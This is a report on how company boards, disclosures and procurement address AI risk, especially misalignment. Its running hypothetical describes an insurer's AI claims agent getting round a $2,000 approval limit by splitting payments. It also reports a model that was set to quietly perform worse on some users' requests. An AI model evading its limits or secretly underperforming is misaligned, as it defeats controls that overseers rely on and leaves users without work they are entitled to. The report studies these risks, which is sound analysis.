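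In Boeing's case, detailed papers helped the directors because they showed that the board received bad news and that management acted on it. This should weaken a company lawyer's case for keeping the engineer's ticket out of the insurer's board pack. The lawyer would still have some reason for concern, since customers or regulators could use the ticket in other proceedings.

Courts do sometimes let oversight claims proceed. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss one involving the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Akin describes another surviving case, about failures to deal with sexual misconduct at work. In July 2025, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers over Facebook users' privacy went to trial, but the parties settled on the second day. Yehonatan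 Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this was perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company.

### Does the duty cover AI?

Directors' duty of oversight can extend to AI risk, but courts have said almost nothing about how. As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The law firms Fenwick (2026) and Akerman expect the duty to matter most where AI is central to the business. Both sell advice on this subject, but their reading follows from *Marchand*. AI is hardly mission critical for a furniture maker with a chatbot on its website. An insurer whose AI agent settles 18,000 claims a quarter would find that harder to argue, because paying claims is its core business and the law regulates how it pays them.

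The insurer's directors might face different legal outcomes in three versions of the case. In the first, they never set up any way to learn whether the company handles claims lawfully, and the agent underpays thousands of customers, which resembles Blue Bell. In the second, they receive a regulator's letter about illegal underpayments, discuss it and knowingly do nothing for a year, which is close to the conscious neglect that Caremark describes. In the third, they read about the three split payments, question the vendor and keep the $2,000 limit. They would almost certainly not be liable in that case, even if the agent later found a more expensive way around the limit.

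The duty is therefore poorly suited to making boards cautious about misalignment. An agent that breaks a company's own rule has not necessarily broken the law, and how much autonomy to give it is largely a business decision. The duty is even less suited to catastrophic risk because directors owe it to the company, so a disaster that mostly harms other people counts only to the extent that it damages the company.

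The AI lawsuits that do target directors are about copyright. The D&O Diary (2026) reports that an Adobe shareholder sued the company's board, alleging it knew that Adobe trained AI on copyrighted material without permission, and that a similar suit against Microsoft's directors and officers followed on 30 June 2026. Copyright claims fit the legal test better than misalignment claims do, because directors who knowingly let a company break the law are disloyal by definition. The insurance broker Gallagher is still sceptical, saying the suits "feel a bit like placeholders" until companies other than Anthropic face massive liability over training data.

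Investors can also claim that a company misled them about AI, which doesn't require proof that the board neglected its duty. Alston & Bird (2026) cites a count of 17 such class actions in 2025, almost 10% of federal securities filings. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) describes an April 2026 class action in which investors allege that the online lender Upstart misled them about the performance of its AI lending model and that management knew of problems with the model's calibration. Suits like this give companies a reason to be careful about what they tell investors, and one way to be careful is to say less.

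### The UK Code and other rules

The UK approaches board oversight of AI risk through internal controls. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a board must describe each year how it reviewed the company's risk management and internal controls, and declare whether the material controls were effective at the end of the financial year. It must also describe any that weren't and what the company did or plans to do about them. The declaration applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, so most companies will publish their first one in 2027. A listed company may depart from the Code if it explains why.

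The board decides which controls are material. Guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the Code, mentions new technologies such as AI among the risks to consider. If the invented insurer were listed in London and treated its payment limit as material, its directors would have to decide whether the limit was effective at the year's end, given that the agent had evaded it three times. They could instead decide that $9,600 was too little for the limit to be material, in which case shareholders would hear nothing about it. But unlike a Delaware claim, the declaration makes directors look at the control before anything goes badly wrong.

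Canadian corporate law gives directors no duty specific to AI, but their general duty of care covers AI risks indirectly, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies that provide or deploy AI systems, not on their directors. In the US, the White House Accord's voluntary commitments include board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), but only AI companies signed the accord.

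### Pressure from investors

Shareholders can ask for more than the law requires. In Glass Lewis's surveys, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted that oversight written into a charter or similar document. Shareholders can press for this mainly by voting on directors and proposing resolutions.

Glass Lewis has had a voting policy on AI since January 2025. According to Chambers, it expects companies that develop or use AI to have strong internal frameworks and to disclose the board's role, and it recommends training directors or appointing ones with relevant skills. But Glass Lewis normally recommends voting against directors under the policy only after a material incident, so it is unlikely to oppose a board that discloses nothing if no such incident has occurred. Shareholders rarely vote against directors anyway. EY found that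 S&P 500 directors received 96% support on average in 2026, and the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees received 97%.

Shareholder resolutions can be much more specific. Wenger counted nine in 2025 that dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, the same number as in 2024, although Latham & Watkins says such resolutions increased over the past two seasons. Fasken found 14 AI-related proposals at the 100 largest companies on the Toronto exchange. Several resolutions at Meta reached a vote in 2025, on subjects including the company's use of data for AI and the risk of deepfakes in child exploitation. The subjects Wenger names don't include AI systems that evade human control.

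Some proposals at Meta won high support from outside shareholders but failed because its founder controls the company through a class of shares with extra votes. Lockheed Martin received no AI proposals. Wenger thinks this may reflect its thorough disclosure, but it may equally be because campaigners on deepfakes and privacy have little reason to target an arms manufacturer first.

A shareholder resolution can influence a board without passing. Latham & Watkins reports that several AI proposals with modest support led companies to promise stronger oversight or reporting. The firm doesn't name the companies or say whether the promises affected any AI system, so its account is at most evidence of changes in governance.

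Shareholders are making fewer proposals of most kinds. About 300 reached a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 43% fewer than in 2024, according to EY. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that filings on human capital, environmental and social subjects fell by more than 30% in a year. Companies used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and the rest in August 2026, according to Keel, May and colleagues in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

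On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. State law and company bylaws would then decide whether shareholders could make such proposals. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and estimates that abolishing it would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 a proposal. McRitchie (2026) opposes the change and objects in *Lobby Day* that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says the SEC staff's partial withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared" and led to only six lawsuits over excluded proposals, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

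The SEC could vote on the change before the 2027 proxy season. Shareholder proposals are one of the few ways for someone who isn't selling anything to raise an unfashionable AI risk with a board. Without the rule, a shareholder who wanted the insurer's directors to discuss misaligned agents could still write to them, but the directors could ignore the letter without other shareholders knowing.

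## Which AI risks directors name and companies disclose

The law and investors put little pressure on boards to consider misaligned or catastrophic AI, so whether they do depends largely on directors' own concerns. Directors mostly worry about risks they already oversaw before AI. PwC asked 561 directors of US public companies to choose up to three AI-related risks that most concerned them "from a board oversight perspective". The most common choice was cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property (69%), followed by significant investment without clear returns (44%) and overreliance on AI that weakens human judgment (35%).

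The leading answer had an advantage because it combined three risks, and a director could choose it for any one of them. The 44% worried that AI would disappoint, not that it would do harm. Overreliance comes closest to a safety concern. If the invented insurer's claims handlers stopped checking the agent's work, it could split payments for months before anyone noticed. But people can also rely too much on an AI system that never acts against its instructions.

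None of these three answers mentions misalignment or loss of control. This is weaker evidence of low concern than it looks, because directors couldn't choose misalignment if PwC didn't list it. If PwC did list it, at most 35% of directors chose it. Other answers could still have been common, since the top three add up to 148% and the total would be 300% if every director had chosen three.

Other surveys of executives and directors give a similar impression. North American finance chiefs' main concerns about governing AI are uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026), though "managing risks" could cover almost anything. In *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026*, Ruiz (2026) names errors, fraud and weak governance as the reasons AI is rising on board agendas. Ruiz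 adds that many boards lack "insurance readiness", but wrote the report for WTW, an insurance broker that could profit from helping them with it.

Chief executives have given far more alarming answers when asked about the world rather than their own companies. In a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in June 2023, 42% said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years. Because of the word "could", someone who puts the chance at 1% might well agree. A widely reported statement, signed two weeks earlier by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, probably raised the figure too. It compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

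None of the 2026 surveys above repeats Yale's question, so they can't show whether chief executives have become more or less worried since. The old and new results are also compatible. A director who believes AI might kill everyone could still choose cybersecurity in PwC's survey, because a board can improve its own company's cybersecurity.

### How MIT researchers studied 200 companies

Companies write their public documents without a list of answers to choose from, which avoids one weakness of surveys. Saeri and colleagues took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025, and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In early 2026 they searched each company's website for documents about AI, first with Google and then with an AI agent, and added its latest annual report. A language model sorted almost 14,000 search results, and a person decided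 which to keep. They ended up with 539 documents, including sustainability reports, AI principles and codes of ethics.

The researchers then searched these documents for 165 terms, from "chatbot" to "reward hacking". They used a language model to check whether the company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks in each matching passage, and a person reviewed the evidence for every company and risk. A company acknowledges a risk when it publicly states that the specific risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it describes a response.

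A company can count as acknowledging a category of risk by mentioning only one part of it. PepsiCo's annual report warns that generative AI may help attackers create malware, which counts as acknowledging "weapons & cyberattacks", a category that also includes biological and nuclear weapons. The 35 companies in the top 100 that acknowledged this risk may therefore mostly have been thinking about hackers. Similarly, many of the 25 that acknowledged the "devaluation of human creativity" may have been thinking about copyright. Apple's annual report, for instance, warns about training AI on copyrighted works.

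Whether a sentence acknowledges a risk is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers tested their method on 500 passages using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, pairs of human coders scored between 0.43 and 0.72, while the model and a human scored between 0.64 and 0.88. The model therefore agreed with human coders at least as well as they agreed with each other, but a different team could easily have counted a few companies differently.

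The researchers also wrote to 178 of the companies to ask whether any documents were missing, and 16 replied. They deliberately left out system cards because those describe individual models, not how a company governs AI. This makes little difference for a bank or a food manufacturer, but AI developers do much of their public writing about misalignment in system cards.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and some of the organisations that fund the MIT group are in the sample. The researchers say none of these funders influenced the data or the results. The findings are also unflattering to large companies, which makes bias in their favour less likely. But the researchers themselves want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, and several of them helped compile the list of 24.

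### Two companies in the top 100 acknowledged misalignment

Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one AI risk and 32 acknowledged none. They acknowledged about three on average. The most commonly acknowledged risks were discrimination (41 companies), weapons and cyberattacks (35), fraud and scams (29) and loss of privacy (26). Berkshire Hathaway, which owns several insurers, and McDonald's were among the companies that acknowledged none.

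Saeri and colleagues estimate that 38% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged at least one risk. They examined all of the top 100, of which 68 acknowledged a risk, and 100 of the other 900, so each lower-ranked company counts nine times in the estimate. The 38% figure implies that 35 of the lower-ranked companies acknowledged a risk (68 + 9 × 35 = 383 of 1,000), since 34 would give 37% and 36 would give 39%. Without the weighting, the share would be 103 of 200, or 52%, which is too high because half of the sample comes from the 100 largest companies.

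Only two companies in the top 100 acknowledged misalignment. One was Alphabet, Google's parent company, which wrote in its May 2024 safety framework that protecting people from misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components". The researchers counted this as an acknowledgement, even though Alphabet was conceding that the framework might not yet cover the risk. Another passage they filed under misalignment describes a risk closer to what a deployer might face, that AI agents can take "misaligned actions" that conflict with a company's guidelines and policies.

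The two companies in the top 100 that acknowledged misalignment both develop general-purpose AI models. The study reports that 15% of the 13 such developers acknowledged it, which is two companies, so none of the other 87 companies did.

The study's weighting implies that none of the 100 lower-ranked companies in the sample acknowledged misalignment either. Each of them counts nine times, so a single acknowledgment would have raised the estimate for the top 1,000 to 1.1%. The published estimate is 0.2%, which accounts for only the two developers. But a sample of 100 can miss something rare. By the study's own margin of error, up to 27 of the 900 lower-ranked companies might have acknowledged misalignment without appearing in the sample.

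The sample contains 39 companies in finance and insurance. Of the 21 that are in the top 100, 52% acknowledged fraud, 48% acknowledged discrimination, and 43% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. None of the 39 acknowledged misalignment, which is the risk the invented insurer would be disclosing if it published a sentence about an AI agent that works around its payment limit.

Disclosures of catastrophic risks were nearly as rare. Four companies in the top 100 acknowledged "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception or weapons development that could enable mass harm. No company in the top 100 acknowledged the risk that competition will lead developers to release unsafe systems. Wolters Kluwer, a software company in the lower-ranked group, did so in an e-book, warning that some vendors may be tempted to "cut corners" to stay competitive.

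The study covers Google and Meta but not several of the developers that write most about misalignment, because it sampled only listed companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had no listed shares at the time, although Anthropic has since filed to go public.

### How the disclosures compare with experts' ratings

If misalignment were a minor risk, it would be about right for only two companies out of 100 to disclose it. To check whether it is minor, Saeri and colleagues used their companion study, in which 272 AI risk experts rated the same risks over three rounds. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures against it.

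| Risk | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4 |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 53.4% | 0 |
| False information | 51.9% | 16 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 35 |
| Concentration of power | 49.6% | 0 |
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 41 |
| Misalignment | 39.3% | 2 |
| Fraud and scams | 35.8% | 29 |

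Across the 23 risks, experts' severity ratings did not clearly correlate with how often companies acknowledged each risk. The rank correlation was −0.16, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. With so few risks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.54 to 0.28, which rules out a strong match but not a weak one.

The experts rated discrimination and misalignment (AI pursuing the wrong goal) almost the same, yet 41 companies acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. A likely reason is that discrimination was illegal long before companies used AI, so they already had policies and staff to prevent it, while hardly any company has a department for misalignment.

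A mismatch with the experts isn't necessarily a failure, because the experts rated harm to the world, while an annual report mostly describes harm to the company. Companies did pay some attention to their own exposure. The experts also rated each industry's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. But even when the experts rated an industry extremely vulnerable to a risk, as they did finance and insurance for misalignment, companies left the risk unacknowledged 77% of the time.

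The experts may also be too pessimistic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If those risks were independent, even a 10% chance for each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within about four years. The risks surely aren't independent, since one disaster could fall under several headings, so the ratings don't imply a figure that high. Still, a board that thought carefully about the ratings could find them implausible and leave misalignment out of its annual report.

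This excuse is less convincing for developers. The experts rated each kind of company's responsibility for dealing with each risk, and gave general-purpose developers 4.9 out of 5 for misalignment and 4.6 for discrimination. Yet 11 of the 13 developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Even deployers such as the invented insurer, which can't retrain a model, got 3.8 for misalignment.

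### Annual reports in the US

Some studies of annual reports cover many more companies, in less detail. US public companies file these reports on Form 10-K, which includes a section for risk factors, the most significant risks to the company or its shares. Lawyers check this section carefully because false or incomplete statements can lead to fines, lawsuits or criminal charges.

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. When the researchers checked 385 matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

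Some mentions of AI don't describe a risk. Of 495 AI sentences from the risk sections of 50 companies, 51 were discarded because they were headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI". The mentions are also short. Companies wrote an average of 2.7 different sentences about AI risk for 2024, while the whole risk section runs to about 13 pages at Fortune 500 companies.

Companies disclosed legal and competitive risks most often. A typical company warned that new AI laws might raise its costs or that competitors might use AI better. Companies mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems more often than before, but many described the risks in general terms or didn't explain what they were doing about them.

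Twenty-six percent of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. This can be reasonable, since a property company with no AI products can still lose money to a scammer who uses AI to imitate the chief executive's voice. But some of these companies may have added a paragraph only because others had one.

### Annual reports in the UK

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to distinguish serious accounts of AI risk from mere mentions, which a simple count can't do. With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Among reports published in 2025, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. But only 4.3% did so substantively, meaning that they explained how the harm could happen and named specific controls,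 systems or targets.

It would be easy to conclude that the rest was boilerplate, meaning language so general that any company could print it unchanged. In fact, only about 11% of the reports that mentioned AI risk fell into that group. Most (78.5%) were "moderate", which means they named a particular area of risk but not how the harm might happen or what the company was doing about it. The invented insurer could write about its claims agent at any of these levels:

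- Boilerplate: "AI is developing quickly and could affect our business and results."
- Moderate: "Our use of AI to settle claims could lead to incorrect payments."
- Substantive: "Our AI claims agent avoided the $2,000 approval limit on three claims in spring 2026 by splitting each payment in two. We switched off its payments for six days, until our payment system could reject a second payment on the same claim."

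Only the substantive version would let an investor ask a useful question at the annual meeting. It would also be very unusual, because companies almost never admit in their annual reports that AI has already done harm. Jaworski and Sutton found that four of the 9,821 reports described a real incident caused by AI. Companies have certainly had more incidents than that, so annual reports are a poor place to look for them.

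The 4.3% figure probably somewhat understates the share of companies that say anything concrete. Each report gets the rating that most of its AI risk passages share, so a report with one detailed paragraph and three vague ones counts as vague. The line between moderate and substantive is also subjective, as Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge, and only one person labelled the passages used to test the model. A careful reader might find concrete detail in twice as many reports, which would still be fewer than one in ten.

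Jaworski and Sutton's ten risk categories don't include misalignment. An agent that evades its payment limit would probably go under "operational/technical", along with software that crashes. Like PwC's ranking, the UK study therefore can't show how many people had misalignment in mind. But before fixing the categories, Jaworski and Sutton had the model label 100 passages without preset categories, and all of the resulting themes fitted into the ten. This suggests that few companies were writing about AI systems working against the people in charge of them, because that theme would probably have stood out.

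### Why the counts differ

The Conference Board found that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The 2025 figure is the highest estimate, more than double the lowest ones. Much of the difference comes from which companies each study covers and what it counts as disclosing a risk.

| Study | Companies | Documents | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
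| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | Disclosures in 2025 | Disclosing AI as a risk | 83% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | FTSE 100, the largest companies listed in London | Annual reports published in 2025 | A downside that the company attributes to AI | 69% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 100 largest in the world | Annual reports and other public documents, to early 2026 | At least one of 24 specific AI risks | 68% |
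| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All US companies that file a 10-K | 10-Ks for 2024 | An AI term in the risk section | 43% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK companies listed in London | Annual reports published in 2025 | A downside that the company attributes to AI | 41% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1,000 largest in the world | Annual reports and other public documents, to early 2026 | At least one of 24 specific AI risks | 38% |

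Company size explains much of the difference in disclosure rates. In the UK study, 68.6% of FTSE 100 reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, London's lightly regulated market for smaller companies. The two US figures, 83% of the S&P 500 and 43% of all companies that file a 10-K, are also compatible, because the S&P 500 is too small a part of the total to raise the average much. Roughly 7,000 companies file a 10-K each year, and 43% of them is about 3,000. If 83% of the S&P 500, or 415 companies, mentioned AI risk, then about 2,600 of the other 6,500 did, or 40%.

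But size can't explain why the world's 100 largest companies score lower than the S&P 500, whose members are mostly smaller. The gap is probably due to how a risk is defined. The 24 risks on the MIT list are harms that AI might cause, such as discrimination or false information. A company that warns only that its competitors might make better use of AI, or that new AI laws will be expensive, has disclosed AI as a risk in the ordinary sense, but neither warning fits well under any of the 24. These warnings are among the most common in US filings, so leaving them out could easily lower the count by 15 points. Nationality may also matter, because the MIT sample includes many companies from China and elsewhere that don't file a 10-K.

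The share of companies that mention AI risk also depends on the year. In the UK, it rose from 30.4% of reports to 41.2% in one year, and reached 66.4% among the 339 reports that Jaworski and Sutton had collected by April 2026. Any count from 2024 is already badly out of date, and the 66.4% figure will change as more companies report.

A director checking whether the company is behind its peers should therefore compare it with companies of similar size, in the same country and year. But none of these counts is a good measure of how well companies understand AI. Only the MIT study separates misalignment from other AI risks, and it finds that 2% of the top 100 companies disclose misalignment, compared with 68% that disclose any AI risk.

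### Does silence mean that nobody inside is worried?

A company can manage a risk without disclosing it. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) reports that 51% of companies have formalised their approach to AI risk, according to their chief executives. That is more than the 38% of large companies that publicly acknowledged a specific AI risk, but PwC surveyed a different group, and a formal approach may be little more than a policy on chatbots. Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some action against AI risks while only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described action without acknowledging a risk.

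Many companies also have no duty to mention misalignment. US filings cover the most significant risks to the company, so the hypothetical insurer would not have to disclose its three split payments, however long its board discussed them. It would not have to disclose catastrophic risk either, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Lawyers strongly influence what companies do mention, and their main aim is to limit liability. Shareholders may sue a company for hiding a risk if an AI system causes a loss it never warned about, or for misdescribing its controls if it described them in detail and they failed. Companies can also get into trouble for warning that something "could" happen when it already has, which is a problem for an insurer whose agent has already evaded its limit. The safest course is often to name many risks and say little about each, which is close to what Jaworski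 and Sutton found. They list liability as one possible reason for vague disclosure, along with inexperience and the way annual reports are usually written.

This explains vague disclosures better than it explains why most companies don't mention misalignment at all. A lawyer who wants to protect the company has good reason to list another risk, because a sentence warning that AI systems "may act in ways we did not intend" is easy to add and might help in court. Companies have added such sentences about discrimination, malware and copyright. If someone had raised misalignment with the people who draft the annual reports, we would expect many more than two of the 100 largest companies to mention it. That so few do is fairly good evidence that the concern rarely reaches those people. It is weaker evidence about boards, because a director may have asked about misalignment at a meeting the drafters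 didn't know about.

Developers' silence about misalignment in these documents is almost no evidence that they are unaware of it, because they discuss it in system cards, which the study left out. The silence does suggest that they write about misalignment mainly for technical readers and much less for investors.

Mentioning a risk doesn't show that anyone is worried about it either. The insurer's lawyers could copy a paragraph on AI from a competitor's filing without any director reading it. Researchers could learn more if several insurers let them read risk registers and board minutes in confidence, so they could compare what directors discussed with what the companies published. More easily, PwC could offer "AI systems acting against our instructions" as an answer in its next survey and publish the result, even if few directors choose it.

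The next annual reports will be a better test of whether companies disclose misalignment risk. Two-thirds of the documents in the MIT study date from 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and before the White House Accord put superintelligence in the news. If the same 200 companies still don't mention misalignment in their reports for 2026, it will be much harder to argue that they hadn't had time to respond.

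## What companies ask for when they buy AI

A company that never mentions misalignment to investors could still ask a vendor about it in private. The best time to ask is before signing, when the vendor wants the sale and the buyer can walk away. A purchase usually starts with a business case, followed by vendor selection, a security and privacy review, a contract, an insurance check and final approval. Several surveys cover what buyers want from AI vendors, but their published results don't mention whether an AI system stays within its limits.

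### The business case and the buying group

The department that wants a system normally makes the case for it. At the invented insurer, the head of claims would compare the vendor's fee with the expected saving in handling costs. The comparison should also include the cost of an agent evading its payment limit, but nobody has a figure for that before the agent has run, so the head of claims would probably leave it out. The cost of precautions, such as monitoring the agent and keeping enough trained staff to take over from it, is easier to estimate.

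*The State Of Business Buying*, by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that a typical purchase with generative AI features involves 14 people, compared with seven for other purchases. Procurement staff are among the decision-makers 53% of the time. A group of 14 may well include people from security, legal and finance, but not necessarily anyone whose job is to ask what an AI agent does when a restriction prevents it from completing a task.

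More than 60% of Forrester's buyers pay for some kind of trial. A trial is good for finding common mistakes but, like a random sample, would probably miss something as rare as the agent's three split claims. The insurer would learn more by giving the agent several hundred test claims above the limit, with a tight deadline and no approver available.

### What buyers weigh

The Futurum Group, another analyst firm, surveyed 876 decision-makers about how they choose AI vendors. Respondents most often chose expertise and experience with AI (52%), followed by data handling and privacy controls (51%) and price (45%). These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could choose several criteria, and many may have chosen both expertise and price. The share that chose expertise but not price could be as low as 7%, so the figures don't support Futurum's conclusion that more than half of organisations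 now put technical expertise above price.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. When an established supplier had a suitable product, 65% preferred to buy from that supplier, citing trust, easier integration and simpler procurement. Companies that used Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis cited rapid gains in the models' abilities. Trust in frontier developers was also growing, but this trust seems mostly to concern model quality and data security rather than whether a model will stay within its limits.

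Spending records are better evidence than surveys because they show what companies paid for. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, tracked purchases of Claude Fable 5 in the month after it returned to the market in July 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls Fable 5 the best-performing model available, but it made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp blames the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's competing model.

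None of these published results includes a vendor's safety record. Futurum announced only its top three criteria, so safety may have come fourth or not been on the list. Similarly, Willing (2026) writes in the trade press article *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that many companies have focused on benchmarks, cost and integration.

The order of the steps also matters. Redress Compliance, which sells negotiation advice, describes companies that pick the vendor with the highest technical score and only then negotiate, when they have little bargaining power left. Likewise, if the insurer first asked about misalignment after the head of claims had announced the winner, a bad answer would be unlikely to change the choice.

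### Does anyone read the safety evidence?

There is no good evidence that companies read system cards, safety ratings or outside evaluations before they buy AI. The surveys don't seem to have included this question, so some companies may do so. The existing evidence comes from single cases and indirect measures.

Jonathon Ready, a customer who runs a small travel app, did read a system card. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic explains that Fable 5 would become less effective on requests about developing frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who trains small models for the app, objected that a customer couldn't tell whether the model was confused or restricted. Fortune (2026) reported that the decision also angered AI researchers. A model that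 secretly does worse than it could is acting against its user's goals, even if it does what its developer intended. But Ready was objecting to Anthropic's policy, not to a loss of control over the model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) gives indirect evidence about many more adopters. It compares the popularity of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with how thoroughly their developers document them. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in documentation. If adopters cared much about documentation, we would expect popular models to be better documented. However, a long document doesn't make a model safe, and companies buying a product from a vendor may behave differently.

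Public buyers may be more used to asking for documents. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines factsheets in which AI vendors describe their own products for local governments. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-26-04, tells US federal agencies that buy language models to obtain documents such as model or system cards. The memo is meant to keep ideological bias out of government AI, and agencies can obtain these documents without reading them.

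System cards are also hard for buyers to use. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) points out that most are PDFs or web pages that buyers can't easily compare, and that they leave out the controls around the model, such as access rights and logging. The insurer's procurement staff would struggle to turn two of them into scores.

Outside ratings are easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' safety policies on many criteria. One criterion is whether a company has designated people who can challenge management on decisions about risk. Amazon scores 10% on it because its policy lists reviews by several executives but doesn't clearly mention anyone with that role. A buyer could read such a score in a minute, but it rates a developer's written policy, so it reveals little about how an agent will handle claims.

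AI developers sometimes tell investors more about extreme risks than their customers ask to know. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An insurer's claims department might buy Anthropic's model without having heard of the filing, even if the insurer's finance department studied it before buying shares.

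### Questionnaires and standards

Companies normally send vendors a questionnaire about security and privacy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes one for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It covers governance, security, privacy and operational resilience. Vendors can use it to assess themselves, and buyers can use it to assess vendors (Ramel, 2026). The questions correspond to the AI Controls Matrix, a larger list of 243 control objectives in 18 security domains, according to the product directory CyberSecTools.

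The matrix classifies controls partly by the threat they address. The Alliance's 2024 list of threats to language models has nine categories, including data poisoning, model theft, model failure and "loss of governance". Loss of governance mostly means failing to comply with laws and policies, not losing control of an AI system. An agent that splits payments would probably go under model failure, along with an agent that gives wrong answers.

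NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a broader guide. Version 1.0, from 2023, covers safety, security, privacy and fairness, among other things, but has no separate item for misalignment. In the closest item, NIST says companies should have a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and should decide who is responsible for doing so. This would help with an agent that evades its limit, provided someone notices. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI covers one kind of dangerous ability, giving people information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

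ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Vendors like it because an outside auditor can certify them against it. The auditor checks whether the vendor has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses impacts and keeps records. A vendor could pass without testing whether its agent gets around the limits set for it, so the certificate is better evidence of orderly management than of how the agent behaves.

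These documents are still useful against misalignment. Access rights, logs and an off switch limit the damage an agent can do, whatever caused it to act. A security team doesn't need a theory of misalignment to stop an agent from changing customers' bank details. But the team has to know which powers are dangerous, and it may not think to block two permitted payments on one claim unless someone has asked how an agent might get around the payment limit.

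A buyer's questionnaire can even penalise a safety measure. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and admitted that this carried "real costs" with customers. Many privacy teams would prefer a vendor that deletes everything immediately, which is reasonable, especially at an insurer with medical records. But a buyer that scores only privacy would reward vendors that monitor their models less.

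### What to ask about misalignment

The invented insurer could add these questions to its usual questionnaire.

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| How does the complete agent behave when following a rule would make it miss a target? | The number of tests, their conditions, how often the agent tried to get around the rule, and records of each attempt |
| Which limits does other software enforce, and which depend on the agent following instructions? | A list of both, with the total paid on each claim in the first group |
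| Could the agent act without leaving a record, or change a record afterwards? | A log that a separate system writes, that the agent can't edit and that the insurer can search |
| What has the agent done outside its permissions at other customers? | Incidents with names removed, how the vendor found them and what it changed |
| What happens when the underlying model changes? | Advance notice, repeated tests, and a date until which the insurer can keep the old version |
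| What would you do if the agent started concealing its actions? | Who stops it, how quickly, who investigates, and what help the developer has agreed to give |

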